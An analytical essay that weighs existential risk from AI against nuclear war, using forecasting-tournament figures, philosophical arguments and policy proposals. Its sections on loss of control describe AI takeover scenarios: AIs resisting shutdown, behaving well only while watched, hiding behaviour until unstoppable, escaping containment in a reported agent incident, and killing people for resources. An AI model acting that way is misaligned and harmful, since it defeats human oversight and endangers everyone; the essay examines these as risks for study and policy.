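The tournament's nuclear figures combine the chance of a nuclear conflict with the chance that it kills more than 800 million people. Estimates of great-power war cover an earlier step, a war that could lead to a nuclear conflict.

There have been about two such wars per century over the past 500 years. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one in the next 80 years would be about 80%. 80,000 Hours estimates a 45% chance of one by 2100, allowing for the possibility that major wars have become rarer. It puts the chance of any war between great powers before 2050, including smaller ones, at about one in three. Founders Pledge estimates that a war at least as large as the Second World War has about a one in three chance of occurring over 100 years. That figure is a weighted average of three models: one based on the historical rate, one in which a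 few wars grow enormously larger than the rest, and one in which the risk fell after 1945. Stephen Clare wrote both analyses, so they aren't independent.

Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at 0.05% to 2%. The low end starts from a 0.01% existential risk from nuclear weapons. Clare attributes half of that, 0.005%, to a major conflict, and assumes that conventional war, biological weapons, AI and unknown future weapons each add the same amount, for a total of 0.025%. The high end starts from a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in which each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. With 50 wars in a century, the chance of extinction would be 1.5%. Clare thinks this is too high and settles on 1%. He then doubles both ends to include wars that leave survivors but do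 lasting damage to humanity's future.

Clare's range of 0.05% to 2% is the chance that a major war happens and ends in existential catastrophe, whereas the tournament's shares assume that a catastrophe has already killed a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Dividing the range by the 45% chance of a major war gives roughly a 0.1% to 4% chance of existential catastrophe given such a war. That is still not comparable to the shares, because most wars would kill far fewer than 800 million people. Clare's range also excludes the effect of war on other dangers, such as the hasty release of an unsafe AI.

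In the 80,000 Hours analysis, Clare thinks that a war killing 800 million people is about three times as likely as one killing eight billion. If the estimate for 800 million deaths includes all larger wars, about a third of wars that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. Clauset's power law gives almost the same share. The tournament's nuclear shares of 2% and 7% are far lower. They are probably more realistic for nuclear war, because the forecasters considered where people live and what the weapons can reach, which the power law leaves out.

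### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Nobody has observed a catastrophe of the kind the tournament asked about, so there is no record of how often one ends in extinction. Forecasters disagreed even about which historical rate to start from. For nuclear weapons, most forecasters who looked for a historical rate used zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far too small to qualify. Others counted those attacks as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team wrote that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

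Another problem is that dividing one median by another can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's share. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.1% and 4%. The medians are 10% and 0.5%, and dividing them gives a share of 5%. But the forecasters' own shares are 50%, 1% and 20%, so the median share is 20%, four times as high. The shares in the tournament table could be too high or too low for the same reason. The expert medians also come from small groups, about 30 people for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons.

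Medians also don't show how far apart individual forecasts were. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analysed 163 forecasts of extinction from AI, leaving out those of exactly zero. When its annual rates are converted to probabilities of extinction by 2100, the lowest 5% of forecasts are below about one in a million.

People may be bad at expressing such small probabilities. When a follow-up survey asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their typical estimate of extinction from AI fell about a millionfold. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Such errors would probably distort the extinction forecasts more than the catastrophe forecasts, and so distort the share.

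The shares also depend heavily on which forecasters are counted. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the medians for AI were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a share of 5% instead of 18%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, the share was 8% instead of 25%. These forecasters were best at predicting other people's opinions, but they may not be better at predicting disasters. Superforecasters did well mainly by predicting each other, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. Still, a reasonable way of choosing forecasters cuts both AI shares by more than two thirds, which makes the original figures look much less reliable.

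Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. In a later study, the Institute brought together 22 people who were either very sceptical or very concerned about AI. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Karger says that even the most informative question they could find that would resolve by 2030 would narrow that gap by only about one percentage point on average.

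A great-power war was one of the events that would most change the concerned group's estimate of the risk from AI. The group would revise it greatly if two major powers declared war by 2030 and fought for at least a year, perhaps because it would expect governments to spend heavily on AI. This is some evidence that worried forecasters take the route from war to AI catastrophe seriously, though it doesn't show that they are right.

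Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use it to judge whose view of extinction to trust. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) gives a further reason for caution, since it found that accuracy fell faster over time on topics where experts had no advantage even at short range.

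Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance on average, and experts 24.6%. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are now a poor guide to what informed people believe about AI.

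The forecasters would probably have been more pessimistic if they had expected faster AI progress. After the tournament, the Institute asked some participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with the same people's 0.225% for extinction from AI in the tournament. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar doesn't report forecasts of catastrophe under the same assumption, so it is unclear whether these participants expected more AI catastrophes, deadlier ones, or both.

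## The arguments about where the main risk lies

People who accept that AI could contribute to a catastrophe still disagree about which kind deserves the most attention. Four arguments dominate the debate. Their proponents disagree about facts, such as whether an AI would leave anyone alive, and about values, such as how much worse extinction would be than the death of nearly everyone.

### Loss of control over superhuman AI

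Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for loss of control in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, it has five premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing their goals, and can't reliably check which goals have resulted.
2. A superhuman AI made this way would almost certainly pursue goals that nobody chose and that don't require people to be alive.
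3. It could defeat any human resistance.
4. It would leave no survivors, because it would use the resources they need and because people might build a rival AI.
5. Developers would have no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost guarantee extinction. That would make it by far the largest risk, though they don't divide the total risk among causes themselves. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, says Soares believes humanity is already on a path to literal extinction unless countries act together. Others in the field are less certain but still alarmed. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

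The premise about goals draws on two older ideas, which Kasirzadeh summarises. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills people, without hating them, so that they can't switch it off, then turns their bodies into paperclips. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that power could be useful to an AI in this way, but point out that not every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist being stopped. Whether one does depends on the system and on the limits people place on it.

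In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, Klare (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI is likely to pursue its own interests. The attack better supports the narrower claim that an AI system may do harmful things nobody asked for in order to complete a task it was given.

The premise that developers get no second try seems the hardest to defend. AI has improved in steps, and each generation has made mistakes that people could study while it was too weak to take over. Developers may also be able to use weaker systems to check stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the decisive test comes when an AI first becomes able to take over, and no earlier test reproduces that situation. An AI might behave well only while people can shut it down. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't repair once it has left.

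This reply explains why good behaviour in tests can't prove that a superhuman AI is safe, but not why failure is nearly certain. Engineers have landed several working rovers on Mars. They also understood the physics of landing far better than anyone understands neural networks, so much depends on how much developers learn before the decisive test. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to monitor, restrain and interrupt them:

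G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. A growing gap may still leave people with adequate control, and a constant one may already be too large.

The premise about survivors matters most for a comparison with war. Unlike a nuclear winter, an intelligent adversary could search for survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require such a search, though. In one of their examples, waste heat from the AI's power stations makes the Earth too hot to live on. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has objected that a superintelligence would have to give up almost nothing to spare people, and that an AI trained on human writing might care about them just enough to do it.

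Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection in a 2024 essay. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. The comparison shows that being able to spare something easily isn't a reason to give it away. But Christiano argues that the AI might have a reason, and many rich people do give money to strangers. If he is right, some people survive because an AI tolerates them, but they have still lost control of their future for good. His objection therefore lowers the chance of extinction much more than the chance of existential catastrophe.

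### War between nuclear states

Biddle's argument about the Chinese ship is roughly this:

1. People who predict that AI will end humanity are vague about how a language model could do it.
2. A language model's mistake has already brought the American military close to boarding a Chinese ship by force.
3. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so such a clash could become a nuclear war.
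4. A nuclear war could kill everyone.

He also claims that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species", without giving a probability.

Slovic and Lin make a more limited claim about the outcome. In a passage that Werdmuller (2026) quotes, they write that human fallibility, amplified by machines, "may be enough to lead to catastrophe". Their thesis is about what is enough to start a nuclear war without superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on the war killing everyone or being more likely than loss of control. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who say that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and overlook the more immediate danger of unreliable AI in high-stakes settings.

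AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* puts even more emphasis on people. It predicts that no AI will start a nuclear war soon, and notes that concern about AI in nuclear decisions helped move the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The clock's setting is a panel's judgement, not a measurement, but it shows that many nuclear specialists share this concern.

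The weakest step in Biddle's argument is the one from nuclear war to extinction. About a billion people survive the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, and even nuclear experts' forecasts imply that only about 7% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction by 2100. It is possible that the models understate the worst nuclear winters, or that a second disaster might kill the survivors, but the argument then relies on steps about as speculative as the ones Biddle finds too vague in the case against AI. Slovic and Lin's version is easier to defend against this objection, since a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be worth preventing even if it could never kill everyone.

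It is also less clear than it seems that the nuclear danger is better evidenced. The ship incident is evidence that false intelligence from AI can reach commanders, and the Cold War provides several near misses. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI agents can escape containment and do damage. These events support the early steps of the two paths to disaster, but there is little evidence for the last steps of either. The evidence for the middle steps is still stronger on the nuclear path, because nuclear weapons exist and people know what they do to cities, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence.

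Whether nuclear war is nearer than an AI catastrophe depends on how fast AI advances. If Hubinger is right about the next decade, extinction through AI is at least as near as any nuclear catastrophe that forecasters expect. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, however, thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one.

Some critics add that talk of extinction helps the industry. The Nation argues that such talk distracts from military AI that does what it is told, such as Lavender, a system that Israeli forces reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. It also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who accuses Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suit it. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and some of the people warning of extinction are leaving the industry. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, warned that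 AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade when he announced his resignation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that discussing existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. In their survey experiments, published in 2025, more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States took part. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms. But legislators have limited time, so distraction could still be a problem in parliaments.

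### Combination and erosion

Kasirzadeh objects to the way other researchers divide the subject. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about existential risk, has said that his concerns differ from Gebru's, which he did not consider existentially serious. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes slow build-ups from the start. The accumulative hypothesis, that many smaller harms from AI could together cause an irreversible collapse, rejects this division. It needs four premises:

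1. AI causes many harms that wouldn't threaten civilisation separately.
2. These harms spread and reinforce each other through the economy, politics and the military.
3. Once they have weakened a society enough, a modest shock could bring it down.
4. The society might never recover.

Kasirzadeh claims that researchers have neglected the risk from erosion, but doesn't claim that erosion accounts for most of the risk or deny that a superintelligence could cause a sudden catastrophe. The nearest comparison is climate change, in which the harm comes from the total of many emissions that each make almost no difference.

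Ranking harms separately can mislead if they reinforce each other. Suppose a long blackout has a 0.1% chance of causing a collapse when people trust official announcements and a 2% chance when they don't, while distrust without a blackout has no chance of causing one. Preventing the blackout then removes 20 times as much risk in the distrustful society, so its rank depends on how much people trust officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) similarly argues that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of risks that already exist. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

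But people with limited money still have to choose what to fund. Even if they can't rank the causes, they can rank actions by how much each would reduce total risk in the world as it is. Kasirzadeh presents systems analysis, the study of how linked parts affect each other, partly as a way to find out when and where to intervene. For example, it could show that backup power for hospitals prevents more cascades than a ban on fake videos. Nobody has yet done this for AI and civilisational collapse, so the approach is still mainly a research programme and offers little guidance on spending.

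The weakest premise is that society might never recover, because erosion can explain why a collapse happens but not why it would last. A blackout that ends in riots and regional wars would still leave billions of people alive, with their books and most of their tools.

A supporter could reply that something else may make the outcome permanent. For example, a frightened population might accept a government that nobody could later remove because its police are automated. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could permanently lose their influence while the economy keeps growing. Slow processes could then still be existential, but most of the danger would come from permanent disempowerment instead of the collapse that the hypothesis describes.

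### Disasters that most people would survive

RAND's study of extinction, which found that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, can support a different priority:

1. An AI could cause human extinction only if it had all four of the capabilities that the RAND team identified, including the objective of causing extinction and the ability to continue without people.
2. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions would need far less. A false alarm or a single engineered disease might be enough.
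3. Survivable disasters are therefore much more likely than extinction.
4. Effort should go to the more likely disasters, since people know more about how to prevent them.

The RAND researchers don't draw this conclusion. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes in Scientific American that it isn't absurd to think AI could kill everyone. To reduce extinction risk, he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. He also supports AI safety research because methods that reduce extinction risk would also reduce lesser harms that are more certain to occur. He argues that the two aims overlap, so nobody has to move effort from one to the other.

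Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development because, he argues, people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This judgement weighs benefits against risk, and it doesn't follow from the finding that extinction would be hard to cause. Someone could accept every result in the study and still think that a small chance of extinction outweighs the benefits.

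The inference from "hard" to "unlikely" is the weakest part of the argument for survivable disasters. It would be sound if the four capabilities were independent. With a 10% chance of each, an AI would have all four in only 1 of 10,000 cases. But an AI that could deceive its operators for months would probably also be good at gaining control of physical systems. If one capability has a 10% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones are present, the chance of all four is 1.25%, which is 125 times as high. These numbers are invented, and the RAND team's list doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

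One reply is that the list gives people four places to intervene, and blocking any one of them is enough. Running mines, power stations and chip factories without people would need a vast number of robots, which would be hard to miss, so there is good reason to expect some warning. This is less reassuring if companies build the robots for profit, because the AI then only has to wait.

The argument also holds only if "survivable" means that humanity recovers. The RAND team excluded collapse and permanent disempowerment from its question, so its findings can't show that humanity would recover from disasters short of extinction.

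### Parfit's three outcomes

Suppose everyone agreed on the probabilities. They might still disagree about priorities, because the last deaths in a catastrophe could matter far more than the earlier ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He expected most people to think the opposite. The Earth will probably remain habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction would remove nearly all of civilisation's possible history. He thought this loss should matter both to people who want as much happiness as possible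 and to people who value science, the arts and progress towards a just society.

A war that killed 99% of today's population would leave about 80 million survivors, so extinction would raise the death toll by only about 1%. If humanity instead lasted another million years at its present size, with people living for 80 years each, about 100 trillion more people would be born.

In a 2019 paper, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Fewer than a quarter of their American participants thought the larger difference was between that catastrophe and extinction. When the researchers added that the survivors' descendants would have a very long and excellent future, about three quarters thought so. Many people seem to reject Parfit's ranking because they don't picture that future, or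 don't expect it to be good.

Some philosophers reject the ranking even when future generations are taken into account. Jan Narveson argued that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. On that view, extinction wrongs those who die, but nobody is wronged by never being born. Parfit described a case that is difficult for this position. Suppose a policy makes life slightly better now and much worse in 200 years, and also changes who meets whom, so that entirely different people are born. The policy makes nobody alive in 200 years worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Most of us still think the policy is wrong. The case shows that future people can matter even when no particular person is harmed, but it doesn't show that creating more of them is good.

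Another objection is that the future may be short or bad. If humanity is likely to destroy itself within a few centuries anyway, or to spend a million years under a dictatorship, extinction would destroy much less value.

Parfit's ranking also depends on the survivors' chances of rebuilding. Suppose peace gives humanity an 80% chance of a long, good future, and the war that kills 99% leaves a chance of r. Because the future is so large in this comparison, we can ignore the deaths in the war itself. The war that kills 99% then costs 0.8 − r of that future, and killing the remaining 1% costs another r. The difference between the two wars is greater only if

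r > 0.8 − r, or r > 40%.

If Rodriguez is right that survivors would probably rebuild, Parfit's ranking holds. But if Luke Kemp's pessimism about a modern collapse is closer to the truth and r is 10%, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% is seven times the difference between that war and extinction. A person who cares only about the distant future would then have almost as much reason to prevent that war as to prevent extinction.

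### Counting only people now alive

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can compare expected deaths. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction at 3%, which leaves 9% for catastrophes that humanity survives. If these kill an average share x of humanity, they cause as many expected deaths as extinction when

0.09x = 0.03, or x = 1/3.

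The difference between the superforecasters' figures of 2.13% and 0.38% is 1.75 percentage points, and 0.38 / 1.75 is about 22%. The same calculation can be done for nuclear weapons.

| Cause | Forecasters | Survivable catastrophe | Extinction | Average share killed at which expected deaths are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 9% | 3% | 33% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 1.75% | 0.38% | 22% |
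| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 7.45% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 3.93% | 0.074% | 2% |

For nuclear weapons, both groups' break-even points are below the tournament's 10% threshold for a catastrophe, so on these forecasts survivable nuclear wars must cause more expected deaths than extinction by nuclear war. For AI, the comparison depends on how deadly the survivable disasters are, which nobody asked the forecasters. As a very rough guide, Clauset's curve for war deaths, limited to tolls between 10% and 100% of humanity, gives an average of 31%, which is close to the experts' break-even point and above the superforecasters'. An AI catastrophe need not follow a curve fitted to past wars, so the safest conclusion is that survivable AI disasters and extinction by AI cause similar numbers of expected deaths.

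Timing shifts the balance further towards survivable disasters. Most of today's adults will have died of other causes before 2100, so a disaster late in the century would mainly kill people who aren't yet born. If we count only AI disasters before 2050, the experts' break-even point falls from 33% to about 28%, and the superforecasters' from 22% to about 4%. Even the mildest survivable catastrophe is then above the superforecasters' break-even point, so on their figures survivable catastrophes matter more.

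Giving the future a small moral weight can reverse this. By the superforecasters' estimates, a survivable nuclear catastrophe is 53 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Anyone who thinks extinction is more than 53 times as bad as a typical survivable catastrophe should therefore worry more about extinction, even in the case of nuclear war. Parfit would have thought it far worse than that, provided survivors of the lesser catastrophe could rebuild.

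Even someone who counts only people now alive has reason to take extinction from AI seriously. A 3% chance of extinction, with about 8 billion people alive, means 240 million expected deaths, more than three times the toll of the Second World War. Soares and Hubinger can therefore argue for urgent action from their own probabilities, without relying on Parfit's view of the future.

### Measures that the arguments support, and those that divide them

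All four arguments support keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Doing so would remove one physical system that a misaligned AI could use, and make a war by mistake less likely. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that Presidents Xi and Biden agreed on this, and proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate statements if a joint one is too difficult. It also points out that an AI that works well in peacetime may fail in a crisis, because the data differ.

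Pandemic surveillance has equally broad support. Vermeer recommends it as a safeguard against extinction. It would also save many lives in a smaller outbreak and give people a better chance against an AI-designed pathogen. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate a takeover, the AI releases an engineered virus, and people rely more and more on AI and robots as they struggle with the disease. Faster detection would help against less capable attackers, though it might not save people from a superintelligence.

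People with different views can also agree on outside evaluators for powerful AI systems, prompt reporting of serious incidents, and communication channels between rival governments. These measures cost little and reveal problems early. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July 2026 went further and urged governments to halt both the nuclear and the AI arms races. People can support that without deciding which race is worse, though each government would still want to know that its rivals had stopped.

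The sharpest disagreement is over whether to halt the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an agreement between the United States and China to prohibit superintelligence. Vermeer thinks a shutdown would sacrifice too much. For people who fear an accidental war, a ban on superintelligence would not address the danger, because armies would still have the chatbots they already use.

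Klare describes a more modest proposal, the Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House. It would require the largest AI companies to have a way to quickly disable systems that behave recklessly. This could stop a runaway agent of the kind seen in 2026. It would do little against an AI that could hide its behaviour until nobody could switch it off, and it would do nothing about an obedient chatbot whose mistake looks like ordinary intelligence.

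Enforcing a ban on large AI training runs could cause the war that other people fear most. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Suppose that a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, that 2% of such wars kill everyone, and that the strike lowers the risk of extinction from AI by two percentage points. The strike looks worthwhile to someone who cares only about extinction, because it adds 0.1 points of extinction risk and removes 2. But someone who counts only people now alive should oppose it, because the expected deaths from the war are about 2.5% of humanity, more than the 2% that the strike would be expected to save. With these numbers, the disagreement is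 entirely about values, although in practice both sides would also dispute the chance of war and the reduction in AI risk.

More reliable military AI presents a similar difficulty. It would produce fewer false reports, making an accidental war less likely, so people who worry about nuclear war have good reason to want it. But officers hand more decisions to systems they trust, so someone who worries about loss of control might prefer that armies used less AI, even if that AI was less reliable.

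Refuges and food reserves could save millions of people after a nuclear war and make recovery more likely. These measures appeal to people who expect survivable disasters, and to those who share Parfit's view and expect survivors to have a good chance of rebuilding. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, refuges and reserves are almost useless, since an AI that had taken over the world could reach the refuges too.

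An international authority strong enough to stop secret AI projects would need to monitor chips and data centres everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this monitoring as necessary for survival. Anyone persuaded by the accumulative hypothesis has to count it among the harms that weaken society, and ask who could remove the authority if it abused its power. Strict limits on what the authority may inspect would reduce that danger but would also leave more places to hide a training run.
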